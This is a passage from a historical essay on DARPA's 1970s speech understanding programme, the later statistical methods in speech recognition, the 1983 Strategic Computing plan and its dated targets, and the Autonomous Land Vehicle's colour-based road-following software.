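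Hearsay-II probably came close to the goal without reaching it. Erman and Lesser (1978) describe its September demonstration as successful, but its 9 per cent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 29 per cent. Reddy reports 16 per cent semantic error in a larger trial of about 100 sentences, with the same simple grammar that Harpy used. These sentences came from the material the group had used to train the system, so they should have been relatively easy.

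Some of the specification's terms were too loose for any test to settle. It called for "many" speakers, and Harpy had five, each of whom first read 20 training sentences. Reddy reports another trial in which 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system, read strings of digits and one set of templates served everybody. The word error rate rose from 2 to 7 per cent, and to as much as 11 per cent over the telephone. Because the speakers read only digits, the trial provides little evidence about a 1,000-word vocabulary. The comparison omits "graceful interaction", and it is hard to see how that could have been scored. Since the test procedure was also unsettled in 1971, people could say that Harpy had only come close to the goal.

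The table is also a poor guide to which design was best. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II tackled the same task with the same test sentences. HWIM and the SDC system were not trained on their speakers' voices, and their grammars allowed many more words at each point. The systems were also not equally finished. Hearsay-II's final set of knowledge sources dated from August 1976, and BBN had also made large changes to HWIM very late. Harpy's structure had been stable for longer, and because it took little computing to run, its designers could test and adjust it far more often. Erman and colleagues name this as one of three likely reasons for its accuracy, along with better rules for the joins between words and a search that could keep doubtful routes open.

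The spread of results supported DARPA's decision to fund several teams. The system that passed was not the main project of the university that built it. If DARPA had backed only the most ambitious design at each site in 1974, it might well have ended up with nothing that met the specification.

### Did the grammar make it easy?

The objection to Harpy's result is that its 1,000-word vocabulary makes the task sound much harder than it was. Whenever Harpy had to choose a word, its grammar had already ruled out nearly all of the 1,000.

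One can measure the grammar's effect in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Picking one of N equally likely words takes log₂ N bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 words and about 5 for a branching factor of 33. So the grammar supplied about half the information needed to identify each word, and the sound had to supply the rest. Allowing 33 choices for each word gives about 43 billion possible seven-word sentences, while allowing 1,000 gives 10²¹, more than 20 billion times as many.

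A recogniser is less likely to pick the wrong word when it has fewer candidates. If each wrong word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the sound better than the right word, a recogniser with 32 wrong candidates would make a mistake about 3 per cent of the time. The error rate would be about 18 per cent with 195 wrong candidates, as in HWIM's grammar, and about 63 per cent with 999. Real words are not equally confusable, so these figures do not predict how Harpy would have performed with a looser grammar, but they show how the same recognition ability could look excellent on one task and useless on another.

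An average of 33 possible next words may even make Harpy's task look harder than it was. Suppose that a grammar allows only one word at half the points in a sentence and 65 at the other half. The average is 33, but choosing the next word takes no bits at half the points and about 6 at the rest. That averages 3 bits, whereas a constant choice among 33 words would take about 5. The Carnegie Mellon grammars were uneven in this way. In the one Erman and colleagues describe, most words could precede only a few others, while "about" and "on" could precede up to 300. The average for these grammars varies from 10 to 46, depending on the version and the method of counting.

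Hearsay-II provides some direct evidence that the average number of words possible at each point can be a misleading measure of difficulty. In a trial of 34 sentences, it misunderstood four with the full vocabulary and the usual restrictive grammar. With a 250-word vocabulary and a looser grammar, it misunderstood seven, although the average was lower. Erman and colleagues suggest that the looser grammar was harder because it spread the uncertainty evenly through the sentence instead of concentrating it in a few places. The numbers are small, but the result agrees with the arithmetic.

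Carnegie Mellon also chose the difficulty of its own test. It had generated a family of grammars that varied in the number and complexity of the sentences they allowed, and it used one of the more restrictive for most of its testing. BBN wanted a system that could handle fairly fluent English. Wolf, one of HWIM's designers, called its grammar a "relatively habitable" subset of the language, meaning one that a user could stay within fairly comfortably. The grammar's branching factor of 196 is equivalent to 7.6 bits per word, about halfway between Harpy's task and a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

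In Harpy's defence, all this was within the rules. The study group had written "highly artificial syntax" and "highly constrained task" into the specification five years before the test, so nobody loosened the goal afterwards to let Harpy pass. The other contractors knew this too. In 1974, before the outcome was known, Woods and colleagues at BBN acknowledged that the programme's mandate permitted "very tightly constrained syntax", but BBN chose to work on a harder problem.

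People outside the contractors' groups also expected some restriction of this kind. In *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a RAND Corporation study for DARPA, Turn (1974) argued that no computer could hold all the knowledge needed to resolve the ambiguities of ordinary language, so users would have to speak a restricted form. He thought speaking to computers could be worthwhile even with severe restrictions, for instance when the user's hands and eyes were busy.

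The programme's name reflected the same approach. Paxton (1977), in *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, used "speech understanding" for systems that relied heavily on grammar, meaning and context. IBM was then working on what people usually called speech recognition, which relied much less on such restrictions. The complaint that Harpy depended on its grammar is therefore an objection to the method the programme had set out to test.

 

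The defence succeeds for the goal as written, but the specification was weak because it put numbers on the vocabulary, error rate and computing but not on the difficulty of the grammar. A contractor could therefore make the test easier without breaking any rule. Woods and colleagues had warned in 1974 that relying on narrow constraints would limit what people could use such systems for. Turn also thought that speech would become less appealing as a way to control computers the further the permitted language moved from normal speech.

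BBN took that concern seriously and missed the target. Carnegie Mellon met the target with a system that followed the specification. None of the four systems would have passed in September 1976 if the study group had also required a branching factor of at least 100. HWIM and the SDC system were tested at that level and misinterpreted more than half of the utterances they were given, and nobody had tested Harpy at that level.

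## What happened to speech recognition after 1976

DARPA never funded the second five years that Lawrence Roberts had planned for the speech programme, and it did not return to speech on a large scale until 1984. Dictation systems for connected speech went on sale in the late 1990s. By then, the leading systems learned probabilities from recordings, a method that had been a minor part of the 1970s programme.

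### Why DARPA stopped

One explanation, given by Roland and Shiman, is that George Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, drastically cut speech funding when the programme "failed to achieve its benchmarks". That is hard to reconcile with Harpy's results, at least if the benchmarks were those in the 1971 specification.

Elsewhere they complain more specifically that after five years no machine could understand speech in anything like real time. This is fair for the computers of 1976, but not for the faster one the specification assumed. Harpy would have taken nearly five minutes to process a ten-second request on a computer that executed a million instructions a second, a respectable speed at the time. Only supercomputers such as the Cray-1, new that year, came near the speed the study group had in mind.

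Heilmeier explained his policy in terms of military usefulness. In DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), an interview about his time as director, he said that AI "wasn't contributing to national security" and that he wanted to know what it could do "now, not 20 years from now". The researchers agreed to work on some near-term military problems, and in return DARPA would keep funding basic research. One problem was to identify a Morse code operator from his touch on the key. Another was to automate the reading of sonar traces, in which some Navy staff could spot a submarine by eye. The priorities he described taking to the Secretary of Defense included an aircraft that radar could hardly see and lasers in space, but not speech.

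Researchers in the speech programme could answer some of Heilmeier's standard questions better than those on most AI projects, because their programme had milestones and a final test. But he also asked what difference a project would make to national security if it succeeded beyond its researchers' wildest dreams. The 1971 specification named no military user, and a machine that answered questions about research abstracts or travel budgets was not obviously useful to the armed forces.

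The cost of computing probably weakened the case further. Huang and colleagues recall that in 1976 Reddy, who headed the most successful group, predicted that it would be possible to build a connected-speech system for $20,000 within ten years. So even he thought an affordable system might be a decade away. DARPA's funding had also fallen steadily in real terms since 1970, and a second five-year programme would have had to displace something else.

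The evidence is clearer about who made the decision than about why. *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991) lists Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI research, "especially speech recognition", among the subjects Newell discussed. Newell had chaired the 1971 study group, so he was close to events, but he had a stake in them and was recalling them after 15 years, and Heilmeier was recalling them after 30. Usefulness and cost fit together as reasons, because a director who wanted results quickly had little use for a technology that needed much cheaper computers.

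According to a widely repeated account in popular histories of AI, DARPA had expected a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, felt duped when Carnegie Mellon's system understood words only in a particular order, and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The date is wrong, because the work continued until the tests of September 1976, and $3 million a year was the budget for all the contractors together. The specification did not mention pilots, and DARPA's managers had known since 1971 that the grammar could be artificial.

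### Learning from recordings

Carnegie Mellon already had an early form of the method that eventually made dictation practical. James Baker, one of Reddy's doctoral students, had built the Dragon system of 1974 around a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. Leonard Baum and his colleagues had worked out much of the mathematics in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that served the Defense Department. Baker had learned about it while working there as a student. At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek began developing similar statistical methods in 1972.

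In these models a state usually stands for a speech sound or part of one. At each step, typically a hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to another, and produces a short piece of sound. It has one set of probabilities for the moves and another for the sounds that each state produces. If the model has a 0.8 chance of staying in a vowel's state at each step, the vowel lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average, or a twentieth of a second, but it can last much longer. The model can therefore handle fast and slow speakers without a separate rule for each.

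To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the words W that are most probable given the sound X. By Bayes' rule, these are the words that maximise

P(X | W) × P(W).

P(X | W) is the probability that the words W would produce the sound X, and the hidden Markov model supplies it. P(W) is the probability that somebody would say those words. In the 1980s researchers began estimating P(W) by counting short runs of words, called n-grams, in a body of text.

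Roland and Shiman give the example of "right" and "write", which sound the same, so P(X | W) cannot separate them. Suppose (the counts are invented) that "turn" appears 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "right" 200 times and by "write" once. The program then rates "right" as 200 times as probable as "write" after "turn", without any hand-written rules about steering or spelling.

The training program estimates the probabilities for the sounds from recordings. It starts with rough guesses and uses them to work out how likely each moment of a recording is to belong to each state. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats the process. After each round, the new probabilities fit the recordings at least as well as the old ones. Researchers no longer have to go through hours of speech marking by hand where every sound begins and ends.

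Many experts disliked the idea. A Markov process has no memory beyond its current state, while the last word of a sentence may depend on the first. Huang and colleagues recall that linguists knew such a simple device could not represent a natural language, and that AI researchers doubted it could capture the higher levels of knowledge that Newell's group had recommended. Huang and colleagues reply that the model is only an approximation, and that its designer can build any relevant history into the states. If the next word depends on the previous two, each state can stand for a pair of words. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words has a million possible pairs, most of which will never appear in the training text.

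This helps explain why the method did not win in 1976. The researchers had few recordings, so writing rules by hand was a reasonable way to make up for the missing data. Their computers were slow, and Dragon needed a great deal of computing. Newell's group had also recommended drawing on six levels of knowledge, from the raw sound up to the meaning, and people expected the higher levels to need breakthroughs in AI.

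As data and computing became cheaper, the balance shifted from rules to learned models. Builders could improve a learned model by adding recordings, but to improve a system of rules, an expert had to find a better rule and check that it did not upset the others. Robert Mercer of IBM said in 1985 that "there is no data like more data". Probabilities also gave every level of knowledge a common scale. The designers of Hearsay-II had to decide how much to trust a guess about grammar against a guess about sound, while a statistical system could multiply the probabilities and choose the words with the highest product. Statistical systems still relied on human knowledge, since people chose the states and wrote the pronunciation dictionaries. Huang and colleagues say that all six of Newell's levels fitted into the statistical framework reasonably well.

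### DARPA's second attempt

DARPA's renewed interest came instead from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, who concluded in 1978 and 1979 that speech sounds were much easier to analyse than people had believed. According to Roland and Shiman, their confidence led to work on recognising individual sounds and on using the surrounding words to choose between candidates. Hidden Markov models and n-grams became the main tools for these two jobs.

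Strategic Computing divided its speech work by military application. For the Pilot's Associate, an assistant for fighter pilots, five contractors sent their results to Texas Instruments, which was to combine them into a system that worked in a noisy cockpit with a vocabulary of a few hundred words. For the commanders' planning software, eight contractors sent their results to Carnegie Mellon, whose system was to recognise connected speech from any speaker in a moderately noisy office, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and natural grammar.

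Kai-Fu Lee, another of Reddy's students, built Sphinx at Carnegie Mellon in 1987. It used hidden Markov models, had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and could recognise speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. By autumn 1989 it was recognising 94 per cent of words correctly at close to real time.

Harpy had transcribed 91 per cent of whole sentences without a mistake. With Sphinx's 94 per cent word accuracy, only 0.94⁸, or about 61 per cent, of eight-word sentences would be entirely right if errors fell independently. But Sphinx, unlike Harpy, needed no training sentences from its users, and it used a looser grammar, equivalent to about 60 equally likely choices for each word. When its designers tested it with no grammar, its accuracy fell to 71 per cent, but no such figure exists for Harpy.

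Charles Wayne, who took over DARPA's speech programme in 1988, made comparisons of this kind routine. To the common tests of the mid-1980s he added standard collections of recorded speech and annual meetings at which every group ran its system on the same samples. The usual score was the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words substituted for right ones, D the number left out, I the number wrongly added, and N the number of words that the speaker actually said. If someone says "show me the nearest ship" and the system writes "show the nearest big ship", it has left out one word and added another, for an error rate of 2/5, or 40 per cent.

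A group could no longer get a good score by choosing an easier task than its rivals, as the contractors of 1976 could, and it explained its methods to them at a workshop. The shared recordings also helped groups that could not afford to collect their own. Jelinek had IBM's resources behind him, but he still pressed DARPA on the need for large collections of data. Wayne called a meeting on the subject, and it led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes such collections to researchers.

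Roland and Shiman say that Strategic Computing had speech systems meeting the 10,000-word goal "up and running" by the end of the programme, and that the results exceeded the plan's numerical targets. They give no test scores with this claim, and their later account of the position in 1989 is much less favourable.

| | Vocabulary | Speakers | Manner of speaking | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
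| Office goal | 10,000 words | Anyone | Connected, natural grammar | Moderate noise |
| Sphinx, 1989 | 1,000 words | Anyone | Connected, restricted grammar | Quiet |
| Dragon Dictate, 1989 | 30,000 words | One person, after adapting | Pauses between words | Quiet |

Dragon Dictate, from Baker's company Dragon Systems, had three times the required vocabulary, but its users had to speak one word at a time, at about 30 words a minute. Neither system could use natural grammar or handle speech in noise and under stress, so the cockpit goal was still unmet. Wayne, the manager in charge, set a target for 1993, the programme's final year, of understanding spontaneous speech in real time with a 5,000-word vocabulary. This was half the office vocabulary, although spontaneous speech is harder to recognise than careful speech.

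Progress was quick after that. In 1992 Sphinx-II, which shared probabilities between similar states so that each had enough data, achieved the highest accuracy in DARPA's evaluation. The annual tests moved on to sentences read aloud, with vocabularies of 5,000 and then 20,000 words. The claim that speech exceeded the plan therefore holds for vocabulary size. It is plausible but unproven for the rest of the office goal, because a test on read sentences does not show that a system can follow ordinary talk in a noisy room. The state of the work in 1989 counts against the claim for the cockpit, and Roland and Shiman report no later score that would change that assessment.

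### The wait for a product

In July 1997, Dragon Systems launched NaturallySpeaking, the first widely sold program for continuous dictation on an ordinary computer. The launch came 20 years and 10 months after Harpy's test on 8 September 1976, and about 13 years after DARPA returned to the field in 1984.

Much of the delay came from the price of computing. Huang and colleagues described Moore's law as doubling the computing power a given sum could buy every 12 to 18 months. Even at the slower rate, that power would grow about a hundredfold in ten years, so $20,000 in 1986 would have bought roughly what $2 million had bought in 1976. Reddy's forecast was not absurd for a system like Harpy. Dictation needed much more computing power, because someone writing a letter will not keep to a grammar as narrow as Harpy's. At the same rate, the gain since Harpy's test had reached around 15,000-fold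 by 1997.

Baker's company planned around this. Its stated aim was to produce the best speech recognition that could run in real time on current desktop computers, and NaturallySpeaking took 15 years to develop. Huang and colleagues, who include Baker, say that Dragon succeeded by simplifying its algorithms until they gave good results for the computing they used, rather than through radically better algorithms. DARPA could have funded that sort of work earlier, but customers in 1986 did not have computers as powerful as those of 1997.

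Speech recognition kept improving long after dictation products went on sale. By 2017, systems at Microsoft and IBM got only 5 or 6 per cent of words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, close to the error rate of professional transcribers.

### How much the first programme contributed

The case for the speech programme rests mainly on the people it funded and the search method it produced. It paid for the group in which Baker wrote his thesis, and he went on to found the company that sold the first successful product. The same group produced Sphinx. Harpy's beam search made it practical to search very large networks, which later statistical systems needed to do. Huang and colleagues describe a more or less continuous line from Carnegie Mellon's early systems to modern products. All three took part in that work, so they may overstate its importance, but the links they describe are real.

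However, the programme had not set out to develop the ideas that mattered most. Its plan called for systems that used more kinds of knowledge, as Hearsay-II did. The mathematics of hidden Markov models came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, and IBM developed statistical recognition with its own money throughout DARPA's absence from the field. Baker's work shows the value of giving a good research group room to try things. It is much weaker evidence for the value of the deadline or the specification, since neither required a system that learned from data.

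IBM also provides the closest comparison for what would have happened without DARPA's 1971 programme. It released its own continuous dictation program, ViaVoice, within months of NaturallySpeaking, which suggests that customers would have had such a product at about the same time anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because Baker and his wife Janet, who founded Dragon Systems together in 1982, had worked at IBM after leaving Carnegie Mellon, and IBM's researchers could read everything the DARPA contractors published. Still, it is hard to argue that the programme had a large effect on the lag. The case for DARPA's second attempt is stronger, since even IBM's leading speech researcher wanted the agency to help supply the shared data that his field lacked.

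## What Strategic Computing promised, and by when

The speech goals for the cockpit and the office were part of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* plan of 28 October 1983. Charts in its appendices plot the whole programme year by year to 1993.

DARPA wanted machines that could handle situations their designers had not foreseen, which ordinary programs could not do. Its planners made the case with a story from a then-recent conflict, in which one side had a computer-controlled radar that was meant to follow any manoeuvre an aircraft could make. The other side owned the same model. Its pilots approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four aircraft. Programmers at home had to write a fix and have it flown out to the radar sites, which took several days even as a crash effort.

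### Five layers

The plan has five layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, the equipment and services that all the researchers would share. DARPA would buy 25 to 40 Lisp machines a year, which were computers built to run the main programming language of AI. It would also extend its network and run a service that made chips from designs sent over the network. The second layer is the chips. Most would be silicon, but DARPA also wanted pilot production lines for gallium arsenide, which withstands radiation better.

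Computer designs form the third layer. Some machines would process raw signals from cameras and microphones, some would manipulate symbols, and some would combine several functions. The fourth layer contains the "intelligent functions", beginning with vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. At the top are the three applications, one for each service: the Army's self-driving vehicle, the Air Force's Pilot's Associate, and a system to help the Navy manage a carrier group in battle.

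Each layer depended on the one below it and set that layer's requirements. The vehicle determined what the vision programs had to recognise, those programs determined how fast the computer had to be, and the computer determined what the chips had to do.

Nearly everything depended on the third layer. The planners expected better circuits to make conventional computers only 20 to 30 per cent faster each year, or six to fourteen times faster over a decade. They thought the vehicle's vision alone would need computers thousands of times faster. The rest of the speedup had to come from parallel computing, in which many processors share a job. Commercial parallel machines had only a few processors, and DARPA wanted 1,000.

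### How the dates interlocked

The planners wrote that they had "interlocked" the dates for the applications with those for the functions, and the dates for the functions with those for the computers. The vehicle is an example. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the vehicle's own milestones, and the plan gives the rest by fiscal year, which in the United States ends on 30 September.

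The plan called for vision programs to recognise crude objects in simple terrain in 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, handle complex terrain by 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene in 1992. The vehicle was to start avoiding fixed, flat-sided obstacles about 100 metres apart on a road in 1986, and to drive off-road in 1987. The planners estimated that it would eventually need a trillion operations a second. A new signal processor was to reach a billion operations a second in 1986, and signal processors were to reach a trillion by about 1990.

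A delay to the computer would hold up the vehicle even if the vision researchers met all their goals. The planners described a university robot that navigated corridors by sight and needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. It would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster to move at walking pace, and 15,000 times faster to travel at 60 km/h, even if the scenery had been no harder to interpret than a corridor.

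The layers were also linked. The expert systems were eventually meant to take spoken instructions through the 10,000-word speech system, which was due in 1992 and needed a computer running 20 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional machines of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million.

### The promises

The table compares the main quantified goals with the state of the art. The vehicle figures come from the National Research Council, and most of the others from the 1983 plan. The starting point for signal processing and the year for the expert systems come from Roland and Shiman.

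| Goal | State of the art in 1983 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on roads | 30 km/h in Japan, following white lines with special hardware | 10 km/h in 1985, 80 km/h by 1990 |
| Vehicle across country | About 15 metres outdoors before the robot became confused, at some ten minutes a metre | 5 km/h in 1987, 10 km/h by 1989 |
| Speech in a cockpit | No figure in the plan | 100 words from one known speaker in 1986, 200 words from anyone in 1989 |
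| Speech in an office | Harpy's 1,011 words, with a narrow grammar and training for each speaker | 1,000 words with a moderately restricted grammar in 1988, 10,000 words from anyone with natural grammar in 1992 |
| Size of expert systems | 2,000 rules on average | 30,000 rules by 1993 |
| Speed of expert systems | 50 to 100 rules a second | 12,000 rules a second by 1993 |
| Signal processing | 10 to 50 million operations a second | 1 billion in 1986, 1 trillion by about 1990 |

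Several of the early targets were modest. The vehicle's first target speed was a third of what the Japanese had already reached, although DARPA wanted it to drive without special markings and carry all its computers on board. The 1988 goal for office speech was little more than Harpy had achieved in 1976, apart from a looser grammar. The later targets were more ambitious. Signal processing was to improve a thousandfold between 1986 and 1990, and the speech vocabulary was to grow tenfold between 1988 and 1992 while the restrictions on speakers and grammar were removed.

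The computing figures are rough. One section of the plan says the vehicle's vision needs 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and another says a trillion operations. The planners describe the required improvement as a millionfold, but the accompanying figures imply only that it is at least ten thousandfold. They mostly scaled up their estimates from laboratory experiments, and they warned that their counts of rules per second were for comparison only, because later rules would be more complicated.

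The Strategic Computing plan's best-known example is a reconnaissance vehicle that crosses 50 kilometres of open country, with computers that can handle speeds of up to 60 km/h. The plan offered this as an illustration and gave no date for it. Its dated target for open country was 10 km/h, at which the same trip would take five hours.

### The money

DARPA asked for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The amounts for 1987 and 1988 would depend on progress. Of the $295 million for the first three years, $159 million was for the technology base, $79 million for infrastructure and $9 million for programme support. The three military applications, which dominate the plan's argument, were to get $48 million, about a sixth of the total.

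The plan's summary puts the five-year cost at about $600 million, but its chapter on management puts it at about $500 million. The higher figure fits the rest of the plan better because it leaves roughly $150 million for each of the last two years, the same as in 1986. The lower figure leaves about $100 million a year, a sharp cut just when the planners expected spending to approach its peak.

DARPA's planners worked out the scale largely by counting research groups. They wanted about ten groups for the technologies and five to ten for applications, each with at least 100 professionals, and concluded that this would take almost $150 million a year at the peak. They said a separate estimate, built up from the early activities, gave a similar figure. Either way, the budget was an estimate of the cost of employing 1,500 to 2,000 people, and nobody had priced a finished vehicle.

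### Kahn's programme and Cooper's dates

Robert Kahn had not wanted to promise a vehicle. His first draft, in September 1982, proposed six years of work on chips, supercomputers and AI at a cost of $648 million to $730 million. He thought one or two military applications might get properly under way in that time, and left the others for later. According to Roland and Shiman, he liked to compare research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West in 1804–06, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers could have described in advance what they would find.

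Robert Cooper agreed that the research was worth funding but did not think he could sell it in that form. He had raised the idea with some influential members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million in new money needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal. As a manager, he also objected that without stated uses and intermediate dates, no one could tell whether the programme was on course or what the extra $100 million was buying.

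Kahn's second draft, in May 1983, partly met Cooper's demands. It set numerical goals for the components and named three applications, but left most of the work on the applications to a second phase. Cooper was still not satisfied. That September, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had the plan rewritten by Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Conway's team narrowed the programme and organised it around the applications. Kahn found the result "inflammatory". The plan still had no timelines, and under pressure from Cooper, Kahn agreed to supply them on condition that it carried no author's name.

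To get the dates, Kahn asked specialists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. He told them to be ambitious but not to promise the impossible. Most belonged to the community DARPA already funded. The staff then combined the answers into one set of charts.

So the dates began as experts' estimates of what they themselves could do with money they hoped to receive. The three applications, which the DARPA official Clinton Kelly helped to outline, also influenced the numbers. According to Gilliam's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, published by the Good Science Project, Kelly and his colleagues looked for uses that the technology base could probably support and that would interest the armed services. Many of the technical benchmarks were then set with those uses in mind, which made the reasoning partly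 circular.

The May draft promised recognition of 500 words in a very noisy place but gave no date. The October version promised 200 words in 1989. Having to name a year may have made the planners more careful.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

DARPA was in a hurry largely because of Japan. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips holding a whole processor. In his 1982 draft Kahn warned that Japan meant to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and pointed out that Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade.

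Some people were alarmed by the Japanese plan. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming" when he learned of it. Cooper thought the project was mainly about machine translation and no great threat, but he saw how useful it would be in getting money from Congress. Roland and Shiman judge that the United States was ahead in virtually every important part of computing at the time.

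By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival in Kahn's draft, though the phrase "New-Generation Computing Technology" in the October title still echoed the Japanese name. The rivalry made it harder to offer an open-ended programme, because a sponsor who fears falling behind wants to know when the work will be finished, whether or not the researchers can say.

### What critics said at the time

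Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists worried about military reliance on computers, attacked the plan's premise in 1984, arguing that computers are unreliable in situations their designers did not foresee and that AI would not fix this. The radar story somewhat supports their argument. The planners proposed expert systems, whose rules are easier to change than ordinary software, but somebody would still have had to notice the new tactic and work out the right rule. An expert system might have cut the delay from days to hours without giving the radar any ability to handle unforeseen situations.

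Mark Stefik's assessment in *Communications of the ACM* in 1985 was much friendlier. He found the plan basically sound but perhaps overscheduled.

The Pentagon's own advisers also disagreed about timing. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), by a Defense Science Board task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, called DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to drive the technology. But the task force's members could not agree on when the applications would arrive, and some worried that the services would make the wrong purchases over the next decade because they expected too much too soon.

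The Defense Science Board's estimates gave good reason for doubt. A laboratory demonstration of an expert system might have 100 rules and a day to answer, while a system that lives depended on would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Faster computers might close the gap in speed, but people would still have to extract the rules from human experts, and the task force warned that this could cost more than all the hardware and other software together.

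The study was not fully independent, because Cooper had paid for it out of DARPA's budget and its executive secretary, Ronald Ohlander, was the agency's manager for AI. These ties make its praise less convincing and its doubts about timing more convincing.

### Forecasts, targets or selling points

If a date was a forecast, missing it shows that the specialists misjudged their field, provided they received the funding they had assumed. DARPA had not fixed its budget beyond 1986, so the forecasts for the 1990s assumed funding that nobody had yet promised. The missed dates also cannot simply be added up, because one late parallel computer could delay vision, speech and the vehicle, making one bad forecast look like four.

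People often set targets they may not reach. The planners of Strategic Computing wanted applications that made "aggressive but feasible" demands on the technology. If each target had an even chance of being met, about half would be missed even under good management. The speech study group wrote in 1971 that its system had "a moderate chance of success", but the 1983 planners gave no odds, so nobody can say how many missed targets would have been too many.

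If DARPA included the dates to win votes, missing them shows that it oversold its programme. Congress could fairly complain about that, as could any service that had planned around the equipment, but a missed date is little evidence of how well the managers ran the research afterwards.

The dates were probably a mixture of forecasts, targets and selling points. Those for components up to about 1988 look most like forecasts, since specialists supplied them and the steps were fairly small. The thousandfold and tenfold jumps that follow look more like targets. The applications were given dates because Cooper had to sell the programme, although he also believed that they would discipline the research. DARPA did warn that its charts were not a fixed schedule and that it might swap the land vehicle for an underwater one. But it also told readers that "the goals are achievable under the logic and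 methods of this plan", which gave them reason to take the dates seriously.

The plan set dates only for capabilities and demonstrations. Its chapters give no year for soldiers, pilots or admirals to start using any of the three systems.

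## The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Army's self-driving vehicle was the most visible of Strategic Computing's three applications and the one that depended most on research nobody had yet done. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge, first wanted a machine that walked. Colleagues persuaded him that legs would multiply the engineering problems for little gain, and he settled for wheels.

### How Kelly set the targets

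Kelly deliberately set ambitious milestones for the vehicle to push the vision research forward. He and Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's manager for AI, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers were far too cautious and, he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strenuously, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers still too hard.

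So the vehicle's dates were not quite the specialists' forecasts, and a narrow miss would not have shown that they had misjudged their field. But 20 per cent was small compared with the other uncertainties. The 1983 plan's estimates of the computing power needed for vision differed by a factor of ten or more.

In August 1984 DARPA gave Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver, a 42-month, $10.6 million contract. Martin was to build the vehicle and fit it with the components that other contractors invented. The University of Maryland would supply a first vision system. Most of the other vision researchers, whose work the later versions needed, started after Martin did. Carnegie Mellon got its contract in January 1985, MIT in August, and three more groups in 1986.

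DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin had nine months to get a vehicle running, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf.

### Finding the road

The vehicle was an eight-ton fibreglass box on eight wheels, about 3 metres high and 4.3 metres long, with a colour video camera at the front. It took up nearly half the width of the test road, which was about 6 metres wide. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how Martin's software turned the camera's pictures into steering.

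The program first identified which parts of the picture were road. It then traced the edges of that region and used the camera's height and angle to calculate where the edges lay on the ground. The output was a "scene model", a short list of points along the middle of the road, each with a position in metres and a measure of confidence. In May 1985 the program took 2.4 seconds to produce one, including about two seconds to separate road from everything else.

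It did this by colour. Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, call their most dependable rule "Red minus Blue". The tarmac near Denver was relatively blue and the dirt beside it relatively red. For each point in the picture, the program typically calculated

F = 0.5 × red − 0.5 × blue

and labelled the point as road if F fell below a threshold. It set the threshold by sampling the part of the picture where the previous scene model predicted road.

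The brightness values below are invented, with a threshold of 10.

| Surface | Red | Blue | F | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmac in sun | 100 | 120 | −10 | Road |
| Dirt in sun | 160 | 100 | 30 | Not road |
| Dirt in shadow | 32 | 20 | 6 | Road (wrong) |
| Tarmac with dirt on it | 135 | 105 | 15 | Not road (wrong) |

Dirt in shadow has the same colour as dirt in the sun but is only a fifth as bright, so the difference between its red and blue values also shrinks to a fifth and drops below the threshold. The vehicle could then steer towards a shaded ditch.

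One remedy was to use the proportions of the colours instead of their difference. In the example, blue makes up 38 per cent of the red and blue light from the dirt, in sun or shadow, and 55 per cent of the red and blue light from the tarmac. But these proportions stay the same in shadow only if the light there has the same mix of colours as sunlight, and much of it comes from the blue sky. Turk and colleagues found that the method worked well on very sunny days, when shadows caused errors with "Red minus Blue", but they judged the older rule more dependable overall and used it in all the formal demonstrations up to 1986.

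Shadows were not the only problem for the road-finding software. Heavy vehicles working around the test site tracked dirt onto the road, and repair crews left patches of new tarmac. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the surface. Roland and Shiman report that the same software could find the edge of the road in one test and lose it in the next.

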